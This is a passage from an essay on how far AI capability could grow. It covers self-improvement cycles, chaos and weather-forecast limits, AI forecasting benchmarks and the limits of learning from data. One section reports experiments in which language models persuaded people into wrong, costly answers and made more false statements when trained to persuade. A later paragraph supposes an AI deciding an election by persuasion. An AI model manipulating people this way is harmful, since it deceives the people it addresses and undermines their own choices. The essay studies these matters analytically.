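The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, because only a limited number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

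In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that design faster computers for themselves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the computers are only 64 times as fast after four years as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, which is still very fast growth.

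Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much generation time matters. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same growth per generation, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

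For AI, testing may take up much of the generation time. If an AI tried 1,000 possible improvements one after another, and each took 12 hours to train and check, a single round would last 500 days. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may take more work. Ord expects some cycles, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, to take seconds, and others, such as replacing the technology for printing chips, to take decades. The fast cycles change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out first.

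### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth would stay fast long enough to make AI hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than humans. He thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

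Fast growth often slows down. In 1960 a model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but the world now has a little over eight billion. Research also tends to get harder. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on drug research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling regularly from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more people and money into the work as research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

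Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the rest can't shrink, the program can become at most ten times faster. Shortages of energy, materials and factories could slow progress too.

His remaining doubt is that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller improvements in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Ord's paper weakens the evidence from chess and Go, because their ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth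 in those odds.

Thorstad's strongest point is that evidence about one moment can't show that growth will last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in the ability to design machines have large effects, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would have invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this happened at the beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

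Thorstad accepts that early improvements may be rapid, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The paper described in *rebooting the singularity* defends both a strong and a weaker version of the hypothesis, and argues that the weaker one is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

### What recent measurements suggest

Two papers from late 2026 use data on AI progress to estimate whether that progress could sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI ability with an index that combines many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the arrival of AI agents that write code is 9%, which is below the threshold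 but seems to be rising.

Tadepalli simulated AI progress many times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities, while keeping computing and the number of human researchers fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The greatest uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. His model leaves out the need for computing in training and experiments, a need that could slow progress further.

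These estimates concern acceleration and give little indication of where it would end. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes Davidson's view that software could improve faster and faster on fixed hardware, but that the returns would eventually get worse and the doublings slow.

### Speed and height

How quickly AI approaches a ceiling is a separate question from how high the ceiling is. On the scale with chimpanzees at 0 and humans at 1, AI could quickly reach a ceiling at 1.1, or spend centuries approaching one at 50. Evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore evidence of slow progress, not of a low ceiling, and a rapid intelligence explosion would not by itself establish strong headroom.

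Ord lists several kinds of ceiling at which growth could stop:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, would find some things unpredictable, and would lose a game that started from a hopeless position.
- *Resources.* The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching others would take a long time.
- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
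- *Algorithms.* The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
- *Training data.* An AI may lack the data to learn some skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words.
- *The starting point.* The first self-improving AI may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

Only the first of these is a ceiling for every possible mind. An AI could get stuck at any of the others while a different design, or the same design with more resources, could go further. Parts of a system can also have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI might therefore improve in a short spurt, then slow down when the parts it can improve are nearly perfect.

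Branwen argues that self-improvement doesn't have to continue forever to be important, because it would still end above the human level. How much this weak headroom matters depends on the task. Speed alone could have large effects. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Some measures of ability can also rise to infinity even when the ability itself has a low limit. One common measure is how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. If the system stopped making mistakes, this time would become infinite, but the system's accuracy would only have reached 100%. A pocket calculator that never got a sum wrong would have an infinite score but could still do only arithmetic.

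## How far ahead can any mind predict?

One of the ceilings Ord lists is that even a perfect reasoner would find some things unpredictable. Anyone can make a rough forecast from past records, such as about a one-in-four chance of rain in London on a July day. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast is no better than one based on these long-run frequencies. If human forecasts already reach nearly as far as any forecast could, a more intelligent forecaster can't do much better.

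### How errors grow

In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even though the system follows fixed rules. A simple example is a rule that repeatedly multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.7314159, it gives 0.314159, then 0.14159. Each step moves the digits one place to the left, so someone who knows only the first seven digits knows nothing about the number after seven steps. Measuring the starting number a million times more precisely gives six more digits, and therefore only six more steps of prediction.

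Errors in this example grow tenfold at each step. Forecasters usually describe a system by how long its errors take to double. If that time stays constant, then:

prediction horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives an equivalent formula. Since log₂ of a million is about 20, a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by about 20 doubling times. If errors double every three days, that is about 60 days.

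Chaotic systems can sometimes be predicted far ahead. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but prediction errors grow so slowly that a 15-metre error in the Earth's position today would grow to only about 150 metres in 10 million years. After 100 million years the error would be about 150 million kilometres, too large for astronomers to say where on its orbit the Earth would be.

Ganguly also argues that no reasoner can work out its own prediction horizon for every possible chaotic system, because a general method would run into the same obstacle as Turing's halting problem. This hardly matters for a particular system such as the weather, where forecasters measure their horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

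### Why better measurements may stop helping

If errors take a constant time to double, there is no final limit to how far ahead we can predict. Each halving of the measurement error extends the horizon by the same amount, however expensive the instruments become. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of chaos in 1963, but in 1969 he proposed that the weather is much less predictable than such a system.

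Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the difference. A large storm contains many clouds, and each cloud contains many small eddies. Errors in the position and strength of a storm double about every three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in an eddy faster still. Errors in the eddies then spread to the clouds and the storm.

Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms accurately for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets it follow smaller motions, but if errors in those motions double twice as fast, the gain is only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. Even with infinitely many halvings, the horizon is only:

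7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

The total depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each were 80% of the one before, the limit would be 35 days, and if they didn't shrink, there would be no limit. Lorenz calculated limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Lorenz's idea has held up better than his calculation. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a pattern of turbulence from a different kind of flow. Palmer adds that nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction horizon.

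Eddies in real air also have a minimum size, because viscosity smooths out those smaller than about a millimetre. A mind that measured the air at a still finer scale could in principle extend the prediction horizon again. But the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere contain about 5 × 10²⁷ cubic millimetres, so no realistic network of instruments could measure them that finely.

### Chaos, randomness and irreducibility

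Randomness, like chaos, can make the future hard to predict, because the present state doesn't determine a truly random event. Physicists can predict how long half of a large sample of radioactive atoms will take to decay, but according to standard quantum theory, nothing about a particular atom reveals when it will decay.

A system can also be unpredictable in practice even when we know its rules and starting state exactly. Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with one black square in a row of white ones. A fixed rule then determines each square's colour in the next row from the colours of the square above it and that square's two neighbours. The middle column looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut to finding the colour of its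 thousandth square.

The multiply-by-ten example is chaotic but not irreducible, because anyone who knows the starting number exactly can skip a million steps by reading its digits from the millionth place onwards. Rule 30 probably has no such shortcut, but its starting row is known exactly, so measurement error is not a problem.

| Obstacle | Example | Effect of better measurements | Effect of faster computing |
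|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos with steady error growth | planetary orbits | each tenfold gain adds the same extra time | little, once the simulation outruns events |
| Chaos at many scales | weather, if Lorenz was right | each gain adds less, up to a limit | little beyond that limit |
| Randomness | decay of one atom | none | none |
| Irreducibility | Rule 30, if Wolfram is right | none, since the state is known | more steps in the same time |

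Extra intelligence can help with the first two obstacles by improving the instruments and the model, and with the last by supplying more computing power. Calculating *n* rows of Rule 30 requires computing about *n*² squares, so a computer a million times faster could reach a row a thousand times further down in the same time. Many real systems combine several of these obstacles, and we can only find out how far ahead they are predictable by trying to predict them.

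### Is the weather predictable beyond two weeks?

The classic estimate of two weeks came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Later models have raised the estimate slightly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews this work and lists limits of about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

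Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that learned from decades of past weather and forecasts the whole globe in six-hour steps. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have made it more accurate. They repeated this process many times for each starting time.

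The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the state of the atmosphere, but they reduced the average forecast error after ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% for every starting time. In a subset tuned over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the tuning used the weather that came afterwards. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist. They think the simplest explanation is that large weather patterns are predictable for at least this long, and that errors in small eddies affect them only weakly. Some support comes from Durran and Gingrich (2014), who found that errors in large-scale starting conditions may often limit regional forecasts more than small-scale errors do.

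A second AI model casts doubt on part of the result. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. If the changes had only brought the starting conditions closer to the truth, they should have helped both models more equally. Some of them must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. (Pangu-Weather also couldn't use all the information in the tuned conditions, which may explain part of the gap.)

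*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. AI weather models learn from records that leave out small, fast motions, so they don't reproduce the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. The team also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it was accurate for 6.5 days into the past. That should be practically impossible for the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states.

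They also compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version came closer to showing one, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Some of this drop may have come from feeding the model's output back into it 24 times as often, but in experiments on a much simpler system, forecasts were also worse when the training data included the small motions.

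A model without the butterfly effect can't be used to determine whether that effect limits forecasts. Vonich and Hakim have a fair reply, since they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the real atmosphere and not with another run of the model. However, they tuned the starting conditions to fit the following month's weather, which already included the consequences of countless small disturbances. The tuning could have built some of those consequences into the starting conditions, where no measurement at the time would have found them. The 30-day result therefore makes a longer horizon more plausible but doesn't show that a better observer could reach it.

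In the tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the best AI weather forecasts stayed useful for about nine days. If the limit is somewhere between two weeks and a month, a superior mind could roughly double or triple that, but it couldn't forecast the weather for a particular day next year.

A more intelligent mind could still make useful predictions about next year. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reported that its 2013 system could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large tropical weather pattern, about 27 days ahead. Forecasters can predict monthly averages, such as the sea temperatures of El Niño, months ahead. Averages over large areas and long periods are easier to predict because small errors partly cancel out and the ocean changes slowly.

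### Better methods or better data?

Hurricane forecasts have improved quickly enough to show that they were recently well below the best possible. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

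The season's averages are much like the results for that one storm, which alone could have been luck. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, in results up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the center's official forecasts at five days, but predicted their strength only about as well. In 2025, an AI model from ECMWF predicted paths well but predicted strength worse than a simple guess from past averages. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, while its strength depends more on small-scale processes near its centre, so the difference between path and strength forecasts fits Lorenz's picture.

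Competing models start from much the same observations of a storm, so Google DeepMind's lead over them must come mainly from its method. But the model learns from about 40 years of weather records, and without them the method would probably have achieved little. Those records come partly from older physics-based models, which scientists use to combine scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center made this point to AFP, the news agency behind the eNCA report.

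For a single forecast, it may be impossible to tell how much of the error comes from the starting conditions and how much from the model. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit what happened. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting only the starting conditions had, as did various mixtures of the two. They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved the forecast of a second model, Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that agreement between different models can help to separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in the model.

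A more intelligent forecaster could design better models and work out where an extra aircraft or buoy would provide the most useful data. Neither improvement would remove Lorenz's limit, if it exists.

### Can AI forecast human affairs better than people?

Elections and wars may be even harder to predict than the weather, because people react to forecasts and to each other. Small accidents can also decide close contests. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In Palm Beach County, the confusing "butterfly ballot" probably led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for another candidate. A brilliant analyst might have noticed the bad design in advance but could hardly have predicted that the margin would be small enough for it to matter.

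In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that computers far surpass people at chess but think few real-world tasks leave so much room for improvement. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think these tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that humans are already close to it.

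Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone with perfect foresight scores 0.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly tests AI models on events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are about whether figures such as prices or counts of violent incidents will rise. The institute compares the models with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model,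 OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a score of 0.101 (lower scores are better).

By 2026, the best models had passed the typical member of the public but were still about 20% behind the superforecasters. The institute projected that they would catch up by the middle of 2027, but it got that date by extending a straight line, which can't show whether progress will stop at the human level. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the models should match the superforecasters and then barely improve.

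Tournament results are similar. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests in which its professional forecasters beat the best AI systems. In its open contest for the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants, though many of them were amateurs and luck plays a large part in a single season.

The scores can't show how far the superforecasters are from the ceiling. If an event has a 91% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out, then even an ideal forecaster has an expected score of:

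0.91 × 0.09² + 0.09 × 0.91² ≈ 0.082

A score of about 0.08 could therefore come from ideal forecasters answering questions with 91% certainty, or from mediocre forecasters answering questions that a better mind could have answered with near certainty. We would have to see someone do better on the same questions to know there was room for improvement.

Earlier research shows that people differ widely in how far ahead they can predict. In the tournaments where the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first identified superforecasters, the superforecasters were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were looking 100 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the maximum possible accuracy, though the best may have been close to it. Tetlock's previous study of political experts found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five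 years away.

Elections are an especially poor test because there are so few of them. If good forecasters pick the winner 75% of the time and an AI does 80% of the time, it would take about 300 elections to be reasonably sure that the AI was better. Those elections would also have to be independent, but a single polling mistake often affects many races on the same day. The prediction about forecasting has not failed so far, but the evidence doesn't show that the ceiling is near the best humans.

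### Is there headroom in persuasion?

The prediction about persuasion has been less accurate. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 Americans debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a person.

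These debates measured changes in opinion. An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, also from 2025, tested something closer to the actual claim. Participants took a quiz and earned a bonus for accuracy, while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders could earn money for succeeding. Participants chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was human. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points and humans reduced it by about 8.

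Following wrong advice cost the participants money, so the AI persuaded people to act against their own interests more often than humans did. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary online participants. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about trained people, and a professional fraudster or negotiator might have done much better. A review that combined seven studies with 17,422 participants found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans.

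Much larger experiments show that developers can make AI more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use certain strategies, especially giving many facts, made it up to 27% more persuasive. The combination they designed to be most persuasive moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The more persuasive systems also made more false statements.

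Effects on real political choices seem to be smaller. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that this was about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in the previous two elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

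It is clearly possible to be more persuasive than a typical human persuader, and several of these experiments used models that are now far behind the best. The experiments didn't test the most skilled humans, so we don't know how much more persuasive than them a mind could be. There may still be a low limit on how much persuasion can affect decisions that matter greatly to people, since someone can refuse to listen, ask a friend for advice or wait a week before deciding.

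### Control instead of prediction

Around 1950, von Neumann gave a talk on using computers to forecast the weather. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who heard it, later paraphrased his plan for dealing with unpredictability. Scientists would predict the stable processes, and "all processes that are unstable we shall control." If a small disturbance can have a large effect, someone who chooses the disturbance may be able to control its effect. Branwen has used this argument against the idea that chaos would protect people from a superior mind.

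Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong about controlling the weather. A small push to a chaotic system usually replaces one unpredictable future with another, so whoever pushes it doesn't control the result. To steer a storm with a single small push, we would have to predict what it would do with and without the push, so we could steer it only as far ahead as we could predict it.

Controlling something takes much less foresight when you can keep making corrections. A person can balance a broom on one hand without predicting where it will be in a minute, by watching which way it tips and moving the hand to follow. The tilt of a metre-long stick doubles in about 0.18 seconds, so it roughly doubles before someone with a 0.2-second reaction time can respond. The tilt of a 15-centimetre pencil grows about sevenfold in those 0.2 seconds, which is why people can't balance one for long. Engineers have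 built a robot with fast cameras that can, so control at this task can be much better than human even though the pencil is no easier to predict.

Chaotic systems can sometimes be steered in the same way. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can keep a chaotic system close to a regular pattern that it would otherwise soon leave. Within months, experimenters did this with a vibrating metal ribbon. Dyson's objection was therefore too broad, but the method requires measuring the system often, responding before the errors grow too large, and pushing hard enough to cancel them.

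Nobody can yet do all this for the atmosphere. A hurricane releases heat about 200 times as fast as the world's power stations can generate electricity. Corrections might need much less energy if they came early, when the disturbance was still small, but then the controller would have to watch and influence an enormous volume of air. It's usually easier to protect something from the weather than to control the weather, and protection can also reduce the need for prediction, since a farmer with a greenhouse doesn't need to know which day it will hail.

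Human affairs are harder to control when other people want a different outcome. In 1992 the British government tried to keep the pound above a fixed value against other European currencies. It didn't need to predict the market as long as it could buy enough pounds to set the price. But traders sold more than it could afford to buy, and the government gave up on 16 September after spending billions. A more intelligent planner might have chosen a value that was easier to defend, but could not have held the original one without more money or allies.

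An AI that tried to decide an election by persuasion would face the same problem. If it could move enough voters by four points, it wouldn't need to forecast a close race, because it could make the race less close. But if the other side used an equally persuasive AI, the two effects might largely cancel, and the result could again depend on something as small as the layout of a ballot.

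## How much can a mind learn without new observations and experiments?

Weather forecasters know the laws that govern air and water, and their forecasts fail mainly because small errors grow. But scientists often don't yet know the laws or causes at work. A *world model* is a mind's internal description of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what its actions will cause. Every world model has gaps, and more thinking can fill a gap only if the answer follows from something the mind already knows.

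### When the data fit two explanations

Unlimited computing power would not remove this limit. Suppose a large survey finds that 40% of people sleep badly and feel low, 40% have neither problem, 10% only sleep badly and 10% only feel low. Bad sleep may cause low mood, or low mood may cause bad sleep. In the first theory, half of all people sleep badly, which raises their chance of feeling low from 20% to 80%. The second theory swaps the roles of sleep and mood and predicts the same survey results.

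| Prediction | Bad sleep causes low mood | Low mood causes bad sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 40% | 40% |
| Only bad sleep | 10% | 10% |
| Only low mood | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Low mood after a treatment that fixes everyone's sleep | 20% | 50% |

A reasoner should favour whichever theory made the data more probable. Both theories give every possible set of survey answers the same probability, so a billion more answers would leave the odds between them exactly where they began. An experiment that fixed people's sleep would soon settle the matter. (In a third theory, stress causes both problems. It makes the same prediction about the experiment as the second theory, so telling those two apart would take another experiment.)

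A clever mind might avoid running an experiment by finding one that happened by accident. If roadworks once kept the residents of some streets awake, and a health survey recorded their moods that month, comparing them with residents of quieter streets could reveal how lost sleep affects mood. To conclude that existing data can't answer a question, we would have to consider every record in the world, including those nobody has thought of using.

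Records of other people's decisions can also mislead a learner. Genewein and colleagues note that watching others is sometimes not enough to learn how to act. For example, if doctors gave a helpful drug mainly to patients who looked very ill but didn't record how the patients looked, the records could make the drug seem harmful.

### How many examples does a learner need?

Even when data can settle a question, a learner may not have enough of it. The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, however much computing power it has. The standard way to calculate it comes from a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

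Suppose a learner sees descriptions of mushrooms, each with the label "poisonous" or "safe", and knows that some rule 100 bits long always gives the right label. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules. A rule that is wrong about more than 1% of mushrooms has less than a 99% chance of fitting one random example, and less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of fitting *m* of them. The chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is therefore below 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.99ᵐ. The learner can bring this below 1% with:

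*m* = (1/0.01) × (ln 2¹⁰⁰ + ln 100) ≈ 7,400 examples

After 7,400 examples, the learner can be 99% confident that any rule fitting all of them is right about at least 99% of mushrooms. Finding such a rule may still take an impractical amount of computing. Prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed. If a biologist could narrow the possibilities down to 1,000 rules, about 1,150 examples would be enough.

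The formula gives a number that is always enough, but a clever learner may manage with fewer. Other tasks have a strict minimum. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures either 50% or 55%. A trial that counts cures needs about 1,080 patients to determine which, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other way of analysing the same results is more reliable. Halving the possible improvement quadruples the number of patients needed.

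### No free lunch

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* of 1996 seems to set a much harsher limit. Suppose a light is either on or off each day, and a learner who has watched it for a week must predict the eighth day. For every possible world where the light is on that day, there is another where the first week is the same but the light is off on the eighth day. So any prediction method is right exactly half the time, averaged over all possible worlds. The same holds for any task of predicting cases the learner hasn't seen.

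The average in this theorem gives every possible world equal weight, and almost none of those worlds have any pattern to learn. Among all possible records of 1,000 days, fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. In a typical world of this kind, humans would predict no better than chimpanzees or a tossed coin. Our world has many patterns, so the theorem is no reason to think that human learning is near the maximum or, as people sometimes conclude, that no mind can be better at learning in general than another.

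The theorem does show why every learner needs an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple patterns. Evolution, a designer or earlier experience can supply one.

Experience also helps a mind decide what to think about. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calculates that an AI with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could give 10²⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 500 words, too many for any computer to compare. He argues that living things and language models cope because they have learned which few possibilities are relevant, and that an AI that tried to plan for every obstacle would never finish. This is an objection only to exhaustive search, which people don't use either.

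### The alien message

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message" makes the best-known case that a fast, careful mind could learn far more than we do from the same data. In the story, humans stand for a fast AI, and the aliens sending them a message stand for us. The humans have an average IQ of 140. When stars begin to flicker, one each second, people realise that the flickers form a picture. It takes about seven weeks to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. With years to study each picture, scientists work out that the images show objects moving in five-dimensional space. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what they will see. The aliens turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans secretly outwit them.

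Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. On average, a yes-or-no observation (one bit) can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. At best, 30 observations can single out one theory from a billion. A learner who rules out only a quarter each time needs 73, so even a perfect mind would need at least about 40% as much data as this learner. But a photograph contains millions of bits, and Yudkowsky thinks that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information he had. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", by the third frame of a falling apple.

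*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 post by a computational physicist, replies that the frames don't contain the answer. The apple would fall the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against masses attracting each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, gravity moves each one towards the other by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from moving air to measure such an attraction in 1798.

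The post also has readers try to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both pictures are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's laws of gravity nor Einstein's.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One suggested that Einstein's equations may be about as simple as Newton's when written in suitable mathematics, so a superintelligence would consider both. Another argued that real apples depend on chemistry and nuclear physics, and that a powerful mind could work out which simple laws allow apples to exist. These arguments rely on a preference for simple laws and a huge amount of calculation. They could make general relativity a candidate, but the three frames give no reason to prefer it to a rival that predicts the same motion.

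A real AI can read Einstein's papers, so missing data matter more for questions that nobody has answered yet. Luuk, the Pfizer researcher who proposed the competence formula, compares a superintelligence with Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebra, accurate observations of the planets and the results of later experiments on light. A faster mind could have invented algebra without new observations, perhaps centuries sooner, but it could not have known the results of experiments that nobody had done.

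Luuk's other example is the Higgs boson. Physicists reasoned in 1964 that this particle should exist, but only an experiment could confirm it, and they did not detect it until 2012.

### Can a simulation replace an experiment?

If a mind already knows the relevant laws, it may be able to calculate what an experiment would show. Physicists have known the basic equation for the electrons in a crystal since 1926. They would like to use it to calculate the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in the crystal can't have, which determines the colour of an LED. As with large molecules, they have to use approximations. The work grows with the cube of the number of electrons in a common approximation, and with the fourth power in a more accurate one.

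Suppose the two methods take 1 minute and 100 minutes for a crystal with 100 electrons. For 10,000 electrons, they would take about 2 years and 19,000 years. A computer a million times faster would finish the longer calculation in a week. But even the more accurate method can be wrong by several per cent, and a faster computer doesn't correct errors in the approximation.

A perfect calculation can also give the wrong answer about a real object if it leaves out something the object contains. Adding one phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity more than a million times better at room temperature. An exact simulation of pure silicon would therefore badly underestimate the conductivity of a block with this impurity, and somebody would have to measure what was in the block to know to include the phosphorus.

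When nobody can simulate a system precisely enough, even a superintelligence has to try something and wait for the result. Genewein and colleagues expect some living bodies, economies and societies to be this hard to simulate.

### How much faster would a better scientist be?

In a simulation study from November 2026, Luuk measured how much time an agent saves by choosing better experiments. In the harder versions, the agent faces 100 real hypotheses, 10 of which it already knows to be true, and 900 worthless ones. It can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others. At each step, it tests either the most useful hypothesis available or one picked at random. Luuk treats the probability that it makes the first choice as its intelligence. A test takes every agent 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Luuk counts the time until the agent has made every discovery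 open to it.

The weakest agent deliberately picked the best hypothesis 0.09% of the time, and the "superintelligent" one did so 90% of the time, a thousandfold difference. The table gives their average times.

| Setting | Weakest agent | Superintelligent agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, no worthless hypotheses | 22.8 | 12.2 | 1.9 times |
| Digital | 814 | 10.5 | 77 times |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 927 | 51.5 | 18 times |
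| Physical | 80,626 | 979 | 82 times |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 79,062 | 1,846 | 43 times |

The gain is much smaller than 1,000-fold because random picks sometimes succeed. If 1% of the available hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent chooses a useful one about 90.1% of the time and the weakest agent about 1.09% of the time, a ratio of 83.

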